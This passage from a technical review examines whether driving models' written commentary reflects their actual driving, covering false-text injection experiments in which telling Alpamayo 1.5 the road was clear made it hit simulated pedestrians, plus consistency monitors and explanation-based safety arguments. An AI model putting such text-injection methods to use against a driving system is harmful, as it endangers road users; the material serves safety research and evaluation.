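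Alpamayo 1.5's low figure, 71 in 155, is partly due to how it was measured. The researchers recorded which side of the car's initial heading the path ended on, and on a bending road this can differ from the direction the car moved within its lane. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a path that correctly nudged left but ended 6.58 metres to the right because the lane curved right. When the researchers judged 100 accurate, sensible commentaries from Alpamayo 1.5 in context, the path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that the model's commentary contradicts its driving half the time.

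Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the text depends on the scene. They used an image editor to remove the object that each model had named as its reason, then reran the model. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, and discarded edits that left traces such as the glow of a removed car's tail lights. The new text never mentioned the missing object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the objects in the commentary come from the images, although the new path did not always match the new text.

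### Injecting false text into a moving car

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares what agreement between a model's text and its driving suggests with what happens when the text is changed. The Uber researchers ran ORION and two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator, using scenarios that each contained one important thing, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light. They classed the text and the action as accelerating, maintaining speed or slowing, and counted how often the two were compatible.

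ORION scored best, with text and action compatible 74% to 100% of the time across the scenarios. Alpamayo 1.5 fell to 47% close to a crossing pedestrian, and to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking the lane. This is partly because the Alpamayo models slowed early and were already crawling while their text still gave the instruction to slow down, so the scoring rules counted a cautious approach as a mismatch.

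The researchers then replaced the models' text with text of their own. As a control, they fed each model's original text back in through the same procedure. The paths did not change, except for a difference of under 2 millimetres in ORION's.

The researchers took a commentary that had preceded braking in one ORION run, although it recommended keeping speed and following the lane, and injected it at every step of another run. This shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average over three seconds. Shuffling the words gave almost the same result, 81.4% and 0.429 metres, and replacing them with the word "depicts" repeated to the same length shortened the path by 0.846 metres. When the researchers wrote that a pedestrian was blocking the path and the car should stop, ORION drove faster, averaging 8.17 m/s against 6.45 m/s without injected text. In these tests, ORION's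 commentary affected its driving, but the effect did not depend on what the words meant. An assessor who relied on the high agreement score would have been misled.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the injected sentences. On an empty road, "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the planned path by 0.35 metres over two seconds, while a sentence telling the car to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The shortening corresponds to braking at under 0.2 m/s², far gentler than an ordinary stop. The effect grew because the researchers injected the same sentence each time the car replanned. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 14.9 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, or 20.1 metres behind with a sentence about a stationary car.

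In the most worrying test, Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle in the simulated road and told Alpamayo 1.5 at every step that the road was clear and it should accelerate. Without the false text, the model stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the images when the obstacle is visually marginal but not when it dominates the view.

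Four trials per condition are too few to measure a crash rate. Four crashes in four trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 47%, and the difference between four crashes and three could easily be due to chance. The contrast between the kerbside pedestrian and the stopped car is larger and probably real, but the two obstacles differ in more than size. The researchers also warn that the simulator's images are unlike the real footage on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo. The model probably gets less information from such images and relies more on its text, so the measured effects would be upper limits.

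### Why the verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5 differ

Chembu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a much smaller test. In a single recorded scene, with the car accelerating through a green light, they gave Alpamayo 1.5 five conflicting rationales, including ones for an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn. The model produced essentially the same path for all five, even with the images and the car's motion history hidden. Hiding only the text also made no visible difference. They call the reasoning "ornamental", though they limit the claim to the four models and one scene they tested.

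| Test of Alpamayo 1.5 | Images | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Manalu: text deleted | Real footage in the model's own format | 0.005 m on average |
| Manalu: decision changed | Real footage in the model's own format | 0.48 to 0.64 m on average |
| Nguyen: "stop" injected once | Unfamiliar simulator | 0.35 to 0.39 m shorter after 2 s |
| Nguyen: "stop" injected repeatedly | Unfamiliar simulator | 15 to 20 m behind after 5.9 s |
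| Chembu: five rationales injected | One real scene | No visible change |

Most of these results are compatible. Deleting accurate text removes little information that the path generator can't get from the images, so the path stays the same. Occlusion maps can miss redundant cues for the same reason. False text conflicts with the images, and the path then shifts partway towards what the text describes. A developer who tests the commentary only by deleting it could conclude that it is harmless, even though false commentary would change the driving.

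The two larger studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found a modest change in any single planned path. The change became dangerous in Nguyen and colleagues' study because the car kept replanning with the same false text. Such repetition is a severe test, but it is relevant to real driving, since a model that mistakes a pedestrian for a post in one frame may well do so in the next twenty.

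Speed and steering may respond differently to the text. Nguyen and colleagues tested only speed. The finding that the text hardly predicts the path came from left and right movements, where curves confound the measurement. Manalu and colleagues edited decisions about both speed and steering but reported the results together. Yielding at crossings is mainly a matter of speed, so there is fairly good evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's text can influence it.

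The single-scene result is harder to reconcile with the others. The researchers judged it from plotted curves, and a shift of half a metre is easy to miss on a plot covering tens of metres. But the plot's scale would not explain why the path stayed the same when the text was the only informative input left. Perhaps a network with both its images and its motion history hidden is too far from its training conditions to behave normally. For now, 349 recorded events and repeated simulator runs are stronger evidence than one scene, and they indicate that the text influences the path.

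Both larger studies found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to its text more than Alpamayo-R1 does. This agreement is useful because one team used familiar images and the other unfamiliar ones. Manalu and colleagues state that the two models differ only in a later round of reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues report that this round rewarded agreement between text and action, but also that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data. The reward is a plausible cause of the stronger response to text, but the comparison can't isolate its effect.

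### The decision and the reason

A driving commentary contains a decision, such as "slow down", and a reason, such as "because a pedestrian is waiting". Evidence that the text affects how the car drives may apply only to the decision. On Nguyen and colleagues' first empty road, text telling the car to stop for a pedestrian shortened its path by 0.35 metres, and text telling it to stop for a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. On a second road, both figures were 0.33 metres. The word "stop" seems to have caused most of the shortening, whichever object was given as the reason.

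The stated reason matters most for the claim in the safety case. Suppose a network learned to brake at painted stripes, while its language model learned from human-written examples that drivers brake at crossings for people. The network would write "slow for the pedestrian" and the word "slow" would reduce the planned speed, so every test that edits the decision would show strong coupling even though the stated reason was false.

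A driving model may say that it is braking for a pedestrian when the stripes of the crossing alone would have made it brake. Erasing the pedestrian from the images and leaving the stripes can reveal this. If the car still brakes and its commentary now reads "slow for the crossing", the first explanation left out a sufficient cause. Manalu and colleagues ran a similar object-removal test, but they erased only objects that the models had named. Testing for false reasons also requires erasing things that the commentary did not mention, because one of them may be the unstated cause.

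### Training commentary to be faithful

If ordinary training doesn't link the text to the path, developers could reward the link directly. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Writing a scene description might improve a model's driving merely by giving it more computation before it acts.

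To test whether training that improves the path also improves the text, an annotator compared an Alpamayo model's outputs on 200 scenes before and after reward-based training. The later model often planned a better path even when its text was no better or was worse. Improved driving is therefore not evidence of improved reasoning.

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness strictly. The image must determine a scene description, the description a justification, the justification a decision, and the decision the path, with each step depending only on the one before it. Changing the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" would then have to produce a right turn. A model whose path generator also reads the images directly, as Alpamayo's does, does not meet this definition.

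Since they could not easily train for that property, they trained for a weaker one, consistency between the steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, labelled whether each of five pairs of steps was consistent, such as the justification and the path. They trained a small critic called Pinocchio on these labels and used its verdicts to reward a driving model. On about 20,000 held-out scenes from Germany, 61.4% of that model's outputs were consistent at every step, against 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The average path error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

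Foutter and colleagues also had Gemini paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded to the hazard in both its text and its path in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three, which could be luck. Gemini also supplied the training labels and judged the results, so some of the measured gain may reflect closer agreement with Gemini's judgments. Human annotators checked 100 of its labelled outputs and mostly agreed with them.

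Foutter and colleagues say that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could write an account that matches its path and still compute the path in some other way. A mismatch is therefore more informative than a match, much as a strange saliency map can be more informative than a sensible one. Commentary that reads "slow" while the path speeds up can't be a faithful account of that path. Training a model for consistency also makes matches less informative, because the model learns to produce them whether or not it learns to use its text to compute the path.

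*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains a network on reasoning text built from the recorded constraints, safety checks and final choices of rule-based planners. This text is faithful to the planner that produced the example path, unlike the explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote after the fact for Song and colleagues. The trained network could still learn to copy the planner's words and paths separately, so a developer would still have to edit the network's text and measure whether its path changes.

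### When faithful commentary makes the car less safe

The simulator crashes occurred because Alpamayo 1.5's text influenced its driving. ORION's driving would not have followed the meaning of a false sentence, but for the same reason its commentary couldn't explain what the model did. Nguyen and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness, because when commentary influences the driving, so do its mistakes.

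The risk that commentary causes a failure to yield depends on two rates: h, the share of crossing approaches in which the model wrongly writes that the road is clear, and c, the chance that the path follows the text when the images indicate otherwise. The commentary causes a failure in h × c of approaches. With invented figures, if h is one in 500 and c is 50%, that is one failure in 1,000 approaches. A developer who has promised no more than one in 1,000 would then have no room for failures from other causes. Reducing c to 5% cuts the failures to one in 10,000, but the path then follows the text so rarely that the text explains little.

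Multiplying the two rates gives too low a figure if they rise together, and they probably do. A model is most likely to miss a pedestrian who is small, half hidden or close to the kerb. In those cases, the images are also least likely to make the path generator depart from the text. In the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 was wrong about the colour in 13% to 17% of the moments when it mentioned a red traffic light, though real footage would probably give a lower rate.

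Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting false statements before they reach the path generator, or limiting how much the text can influence safety-critical decisions. One such limit would let the commentary make the car go slower, but never faster, than it would on a path planned without text. This would have blocked the false "road is clear", but the car could still stop for false reasons. On an empty suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four runs, with commentary that mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It finished the route only when the researchers injected text telling it to accelerate.

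A developer who claims that a model's commentary is faithful to its driving has to treat the commentary as part of the driving system. The hazard analysis should cover false statements, just as it covers missed detections in a modular car. The developer should measure how often each kind of error occurs and test what the car does when the error persists. If the developer argues that false text is harmless because it doesn't affect the car's path, then the commentary can't support any claim about why the car yielded.

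## Using explanations to predict driving failures

An unfaithful explanation, one that does not describe how the model chose its path, could still be useful as a warning. If a model's commentary tends to go wrong just before the car does something dangerous, a program can monitor the commentary and raise an alarm. The developer needs to know only how often the alarm sounds before a failure and how often it sounds without one. Testers can count both without knowing whether the commentary is faithful.

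Recall is the share of failures that the alarm catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe cases in which it sounds. An alarm's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. An alarm that catches 80% of failures and sounds in 10% of safe cases has a ratio of 8, compared with 1.5 for the hypothetical saliency map in the braking example. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, also depends on how common failures are. Many researchers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

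### A changed reason as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested this idea on Alpamayo-R1 with 1,996 recorded drives. They corrupted the camera images in eight ways: noise at four strengths, darkening, brightening, and light and heavy fog. For each of the 15,968 corrupted versions, they compared the model's text and path with those from the clean images. The text changed in about a third of cases. The path shifted by 21.8 metres on average when the text changed and by 4.1 metres when it did not.

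These figures make sense if the researchers squared the distances between the two paths at all 64 points, added them up and took the square root. On that reading, a path that drifts steadily away from the original scores 21.8 if it ends about 4.7 metres away, and 4.1 if it ends about 0.9 metres away. The figures can't be average distances. Their mean over all the comparisons is about 10 metres, but the model's average error against the recorded drive was 2.0 metres on clean images and at most 2.3 on corrupted ones, so the two paths can't be more than about 4.3 metres apart on average.

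Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted any shift above 5 metres as unsafe. A path that drifts steadily away exceeds this threshold if it ends only 1.1 metres from the original after 6.4 seconds. A car that sensibly slowed a little in fog would count as unsafe. Under the heaviest noise, 70.6% of the paths counted as unsafe, while the average error against the human drive rose by 0.3 metres.

The text measure is also crude, because it counted a single changed word as a changed reason. Priyadershi and Frtunikj defend this choice fairly well. They report that 98.9% of the changed texts had a different action word or mentioned a different object, and that a semantic similarity measure tracked the path shifts about as well. The similarity measure also rated "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" as very similar, though they call for different driving.

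Darkening the images changed 39% of the texts but added only 0.05 metres to the average path error. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that a disturbance may affect the text before it affects the path, which would make a change in the text an early warning. An engineer could equally call many of these changes false alarms, because the car would have driven about as well as before.

| Disturbance | Texts changed | Paths counted as unsafe | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
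|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 20.7 |
| Mildest noise | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 19.2 |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 5.9 |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 5.0 |
| Heaviest noise | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 2.3 |

The alarm works well under mild disturbances and poorly under severe ones, when an alarm would be most useful. Its precision stays near 80% or above throughout, but under the heaviest noise, an alarm that sounded at random would have a precision of 71%, compared with the measured 85%.

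Random sampling could explain part of the link between text and path, and it also makes the object rankings for Alpamayo 1 hard to interpret. The researchers reset the random seed before each run. But if the program draws the words and the path from one stream of random numbers, changing the length of the text would change the numbers used for the path, and that alone would shift the path.

A car in fog also has no clean copy of what its cameras see, so the alarm can't work on the road in the form tested, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't claim that it can. An engineer who had the clean copy could compare the two paths directly and ignore the text. For real driving, Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing the text across consecutive frames or training a small classifier on it, but they haven't tested either.

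### Checking the path against the commentary

A monitor can work without clean images by comparing the commentary with the path the model produces at the same moment. Yu and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, collected 150 such pairs from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove through simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first judged each commentary without looking at the path, and passed it if it described the scene accurately, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense as an argument.

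Fifty commentaries failed, 43 because they made claims about the scene that were false or unsupported by the images. Of the commentaries about following the car ahead, 40 of 52 passed, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding. Eight cases are very few, but the claim about crossings depends on yielding. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

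The researchers also judged separately whether each path would create a hazard. The table compares this judgement with whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre, for the 100 pairs with a reliable commentary.

| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path contradicts the commentary | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Path matches the commentary | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

Paths that contradicted the commentary were unsafe 27% of the time, compared with 3% for paths that matched it. A check that detected every contradiction without error would catch 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and falsely flag 19 of the 91 safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. That is useful evidence, but nine unsafe paths are too few to estimate recall precisely (95% confidence interval 40% to 97%).

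The calculation also overstates how well the check works, because people had already removed the 50 unreliable commentaries. Of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150, 8 came with a commentary that the researchers had rejected. A car would have to do this screening itself, or a model that wrongly writes that the road is clear and then drives on would pass the check. Alpamayo 1.5 may often make such paired errors, since changes to its text can change its path.

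Yu and colleagues then automated the check. In their best version, a language model receives the commentary, the planned path and the path's position relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map. It then scores how well the commentary matches the path, from 1 to 5. Without the lane information, the models used as judges often mistook an ordinary bend for a lane change. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, adding the lane information raised the F1 score for spotting contradictions, which combines precision and recall, from 0.61 to 0.82. A simple program that matched phrases to movements scored 0.38.

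The table below shows how well the monitors caught unsafe paths, which is harder than spotting contradictions. SelfOracle is an older monitor that looks for unfamiliar camera images.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths caught (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe paths) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 |
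| Path coordinates only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 28 |
| Phrase matching | 2 | 20 |
| Two-second following distance | 4 | 33 |
| SelfOracle, better of two versions | 3 | 16 |

On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths, hand-picked from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitors caught between 7 and 10. In five of the 15, the path did what the commentary said, so there was no mismatch for a consistency check to detect.

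Speed is also a problem. The driving model makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and DeepSeek typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one. Jev took about a tenth of a second but raised the most false alarms. Yu and colleagues also tried raising an alarm only after two flagged plans in a row. With Qwen as the judge, this increased precision in spotting contradictions from 58% to 88% but reduced recall from 88% to 60%.

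Even the best monitor raised an alarm on about a fifth of the safe paths. At ten plans a second, it would raise about two false alarms a second if ordinary driving resembled these scenes. Unsafe plans are also much rarer on the road than in this sample. If one plan in 10,000 were unsafe, with the same recall and false-positive rate, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be genuine.

### Attention maps and plainer signals

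Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) had already tried the same approach with saliency maps. They built *ThirdEye*, a failure predictor for NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steering network, and tested it in a driving simulator. Its saliency maps are gradient maps averaged over 20 noisy copies of each image. ThirdEye turns the maps into one number, for instance by measuring how much they change from frame to frame, and sounds an alarm when that number is unusually high compared with normal driving in sunshine.

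The test set contained 349 failures in which the car left the track. Some were caused by weather and darkness absent from the network's training data, and others by faults that the researchers deliberately introduced into the network. ThirdEye predicted 98% of the failures up to three seconds ahead, though only 44% of its alarms were correct. It outperformed SelfOracle, which uses the camera images but no information from inside the network.

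Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, reused the same benchmarks and corrected the length of the warning period for differences in frame rate. They added deep ensembles, which are several copies of the network trained from different random starting points, and raised an alarm when the copies disagreed about the steering angle.

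| Predictor | What it uses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | Attention maps | 24% | 88% |
| SelfOracle | Camera images | 60% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 5 | Disagreement between networks | 78% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 50 | Disagreement between networks | 96% | 94% |

ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles. *MarMot* (2023) had already objected to the computation that attention maps require, since each one takes several runs of the network. On the planted faults, ThirdEye caught 95% of failures and SelfOracle only 57%, so the maps held information about the network that the camera images lacked. But the ensembles did about as well on those faults, with far fewer false alarms.

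Simpler monitors can also outperform probes. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained a probe on the activations of the VAD planner to predict when its path would differ from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average. The probe's AUROC was 0.868. A monitor that received only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the activations to it gave 0.917. The monitor without activations was also ahead in predicting contact with the road edge, by 0.818 to 0.780, although it had no information about where the edge was.

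Advani and colleagues also found that the route command alone predicted errors in the car's heading with an AUROC of 0.795. Most of these errors happen in turns, so a detector can score well by recognising turns. Within sharp turns, all their monitors did little better than chance.

*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou et al., 2026) reports a better result for probes. In simulated drives with a planner called DriveTransformer, a probe predicted collisions and traffic violations within two seconds with an AUROC of 0.833, against 0.715 for a measure of how much the recent plans had fluctuated. The advantage nearly disappeared at a practical setting that allowed false alarms on 5% of safe frames. There, the probe caught 49.7% of the failures and the simpler measure 50.5%, although the probe's warnings came slightly earlier.

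A developer who proposes commentary as an alarm should therefore compare it with the best monitor that ignores the commentary. Yu and colleagues included only simple monitors of this kind and acknowledge that stronger ones might catch more failures. Monitors that use ordinary signals can give long warnings. *EvoEye* (2026) reports median warning times of 4.2 seconds on highways and 2.8 seconds in cities in simulated tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software, at a target false-positive rate of 5%.

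### The claim an alarm supports

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a monitor on a planner's internal activations and its predictions of where other road users would go, and had the car brake to a standstill when the predicted risk was high. The collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% in simulated scenarios designed to cause crashes. When the monitor was set to catch half of the collisions in recordings of ordinary driving, its precision ranged from 46.5% to 63.1% across four planners, so many of its alarms would have stopped the car unnecessarily.

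In a safety case, a developer could use such results to support a claim like "when the network plans a path that would fail to yield, the monitor detects it in time in at least 90% of cases, and the car then stops safely". Someone who excludes explanations from safety cases could accept this claim, since the evidence for it is a count of failures caught and missed. If the network fails to yield in a share q of approaches, the monitor catches a share r of those failures, and braking works in a share s of the cases caught, the share of failures that remains is

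q × (1 − r × s)

If q is one in 1,000, r is 80% and s is 90% (all invented figures), the car fails to yield about once in 3,600 approaches. The developer also has to count any crashes that needless braking causes.

Demonstrating the monitor's recall requires many failures, by the same arithmetic as for planted shortcuts. To show a recall of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch 29 out of 29 independent failures. To show a recall of at least 99% with the same confidence, it has to catch 299 out of 299. The failures must also resemble those that the released network will make. This is difficult because developers retrain the network to remove the failures they find, and those that remain may be of a kind that the monitor has never encountered. Rewarding the model for consistency would also weaken the alarm, because contradictions would become rarer even if unsafe paths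 did not.

Even a monitor with excellent recall provides no evidence of why the car acted. If a network that brakes for crosswalk stripes outputs the explanation that it is slowing for the pedestrian, its text and path agree, so a consistency monitor raises no alarm. The developer can't cite the lack of an alarm as evidence that the car brakes for people. At a crosswalk where the paint has worn away, the model might output "keep speed since the road is clear" and drive on. The text and path would agree again, and the monitor would give no warning before the car reached the pedestrian.

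## From single explanations to claims about all driving conditions

The claim that a car yields to pedestrians covers every crossing in its ODD, but a heatmap covers one camera frame. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that SOTIF also requires a quantitative acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard. A single heatmap does not provide a failure rate.

A large set of heatmaps can also mislead, because a network that brakes for faces on roadside posters will produce faultless heatmaps on every street without posters. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that some explanations of image classifiers look valid even when the model relies on a spurious cue, because not every image contains the cue. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, advises that developers will generally need global explanations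 for design work. Researchers build global explanations from local ones by picking a few representative explanations, sorting heatmaps into groups, or summarising the concepts that a network uses.

### Picking a few explanations

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it (for an image, by greying out patches). The paper assumes that a reader will look at only B explanations, and a procedure called submodular pick chooses them. The program first explains every example and stores the scores in a table W, where Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's score in example i. Each feature gets an overall importance

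Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set of examples is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. The program adds examples one at a time, always choosing the one that raises coverage most. This reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Suppose, with invented numbers and every score equal to 1, that a pedestrian appears in the explanations of 2,500 out of 10,000 frames, painted stripes in 900 and a parked car's hazard lights in one. The importances are 50, 30 and 1. The program picks the hazard-light frame last, but it does pick it if B is large enough, because a second frame with a pedestrian adds nothing to coverage. A random sample of 20 frames would include that frame only 0.2% of the time. Submodular pick is therefore a good way to bring oddities to an engineer's attention, but it can't support an estimate of how common they are, because it doesn't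 draw frames at random.

The method is harder to use on camera images than on text, because a column of W can stand for a word but patches in different photographs don't correspond to one another. The paper suggests comparing patches by something like colour and leaves the problem to future work. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the need to explain every example as a major challenge. LIME took about ten minutes per image on a large classifier in 2016, so 10,000 frames would have taken one machine 69 days.

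### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heatmaps so that a person can examine a few from each group. A program computes a heatmap for every image, usually shrinks it, and links it to its nearest neighbours, weighting each link by a similarity such as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two heatmaps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The program then uses these links to divide the heatmaps into groups, each of which may correspond to a different strategy used by the model.

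In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.) For the label "horse", they found four groups of heatmaps, which highlighted the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a source tag in portrait photographs, and a source tag in landscape photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". SpRAy also showed that a neural network was using the padding at the edges of aeroplane photographs, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

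The source tag appeared in two groups, probably because its position differs between portrait and landscape photographs. Road scenes would constantly have the same problem. Raw heatmaps for a pedestrian on the left kerb and one on the right barely overlap, so SpRAy could separate them even if the network processes them the same way. Computing relevance scores at a deeper layer, where position often matters less, may help.

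Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy finds small groups of images. They built sets of 1,000 images, split evenly into two classes. In each class, a misleading cue matched the label in 490 images and not in the other 10. For simple coloured squares, with background brightness as the cue, SpRAy found the small groups almost perfectly. For faces with a watermark of varying opacity, one group it returned had 30 images, of which only 6 belonged there. For photographs sorted by hair colour, with gender as the cue, they got no usable groups.

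Automatic clustering almost never worked, so researchers who already knew which cue to look for outlined groups by hand on a plot. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) proposes scoring groups automatically for signs of a shortcut, but a group can't be scored if the clustering failed to form it.

### Summarising concepts in road scenes

Averaging heatmaps over many drives produces a blur unless somebody first identifies what the pixels show. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019) identifies them for a network that labels every pixel of a street photograph. It looks up the true class of each surrounding pixel in the dataset's labels and adds up the saliency of each class over all the validation images. It then compares these totals with how common each class is, because road surface would otherwise score highly just by being common. A developer could use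 the same calculation to report how much of a braking network's saliency falls on pedestrians and how much on stripes.

A sparse autoencoder can supply concepts without labels. Gagvani and colleagues analysed their planner's features over 106,360 validation samples and found four groups: slow driving straight ahead, fast driving straight ahead, left turns and right turns. They interpreted each group from its 50 highest-scoring scenes, about 0.05% of the data. Before grouping, they removed features that were active very rarely. This makes the summary readable, but it would also remove a feature that responds only to an unusual hazard. In a separate test, the route instruction and the car's recent motion alone, without the image, accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The summary mostly describes manoeuvres, so it explains little about why the car yields.

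Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, obtained a more useful result from GTRS, a planner that scores possible paths separately for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. They found that features responding to a car ahead also influenced the traffic-light score. They attribute this to the planner learning a correlation instead of the light itself, since a car close in front often means a junction. An engineer could easily miss this in a single heatmap, where a red patch on the car ahead looks sensible.

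They then switched off three features that seemed harmful. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, the overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so some of the gain may come from more cautious driving. Switching off three random features would show how much the choice of features mattered.

Inserting the autoencoder also lowered the planner's driving score from 0.524 to 0.496, even though it reproduced more than 99% of the variation in the activations. A safety case that cited the summary would therefore describe a planner that drives slightly worse than the one in the car. Motzkus and Bernhard also say that giving every feature a clear meaning is "generally not feasible".

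### What 300 clean frames can show

None of these methods produces a failure rate. To estimate one, a developer has to draw frames at random and count the failures. Suppose the developer draws 300 frames independently from road recordings, and every explanation shows the network relying on something sensible. Let p be the share of all frames in which the network relies on the wrong thing. If the explanations always expose wrong reliance, the chance of finding none in 300 frames is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that p is no higher than about 1%. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of frames, gives the same bound.

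Explanations miss some cases. If the method exposes wrong reliance with probability d, the bound becomes

p < 3 / (n × d)

If d is 60%, the bound rises to about 1.7%. In the braking example, the map still looked sensible 60% of the time when the network did not rely on the pedestrian, so d is 40% and the bound is 2.5%. If d is zero, there is no bound, because a good network and a bad one produce clean frames equally often. The developer has to measure d with planted shortcuts.

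Many explanation methods are also unlikely to produce 300 maps without a strange one. The method in the braking example gives a strange map 10% of the time even when the network relies on the pedestrian, so a flawless network would produce about 30 strange maps in 300. An assessor who receives 300 maps with no strange ones from such a method should ask whether the developer left any out. Even if the developer knew both error rates exactly, 30 strange maps in 300 would only put an upper bound of about 11% on how often the network relies on the wrong thing. Reducing the bound to 1% would take about 28,000 frames.

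### Frames from the same drive

These calculations assume independent frames, and neighbouring frames from one drive are nearly copies of each other. Suppose the 300 frames are ten from each of 30 drives. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of frames by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 frames count as about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If frames within a drive always agree, the 300 count as 30.

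| Chance that a map exposes wrong reliance | Bound from 300 independent frames | Bound if each drive counts once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 16% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 24% |
| 0% | None | None |

The developer can't estimate ρ, the correlation between verdicts from the same drive, when all 300 verdicts are good, because they don't show whether bad verdicts would cluster. A cautious assessor would therefore use the number of drives as the sample size, rather than the number of verdicts.

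Even drives may not be independent. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the NAVSIM data as strongly correlated, with several scenes from one recording and scenes from the same place on different dates. They suspected that one type of autoencoder was memorising particular scenarios. When they trained probes on its features, they kept entire recordings out of the training data so that memorisation would not raise the test scores. A developer sampling frames for a safety case should apply the same rule to streets and dates.

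### One per cent of frames

At ten plans a second, 1% of frames is 360 frames in an hour of driving. The bound on p is the same whether these are 360 isolated tenths of a second or a single stretch of 36 seconds. Burton points out that later processing may filter out scattered errors, while consecutive ones may be harder to detect.

Serious crashes occur in far fewer than 1% of frames. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 3.3 million hours of driving, or 120 billion frames at 10 frames per second. A 1% bound would still allow the model to rely on the wrong cue in 1.2 billion of those frames. Most of these errors would be harmless, because the road is clear or the right cue would have led to the same path, but the 300 maps can't show that all of them would be.

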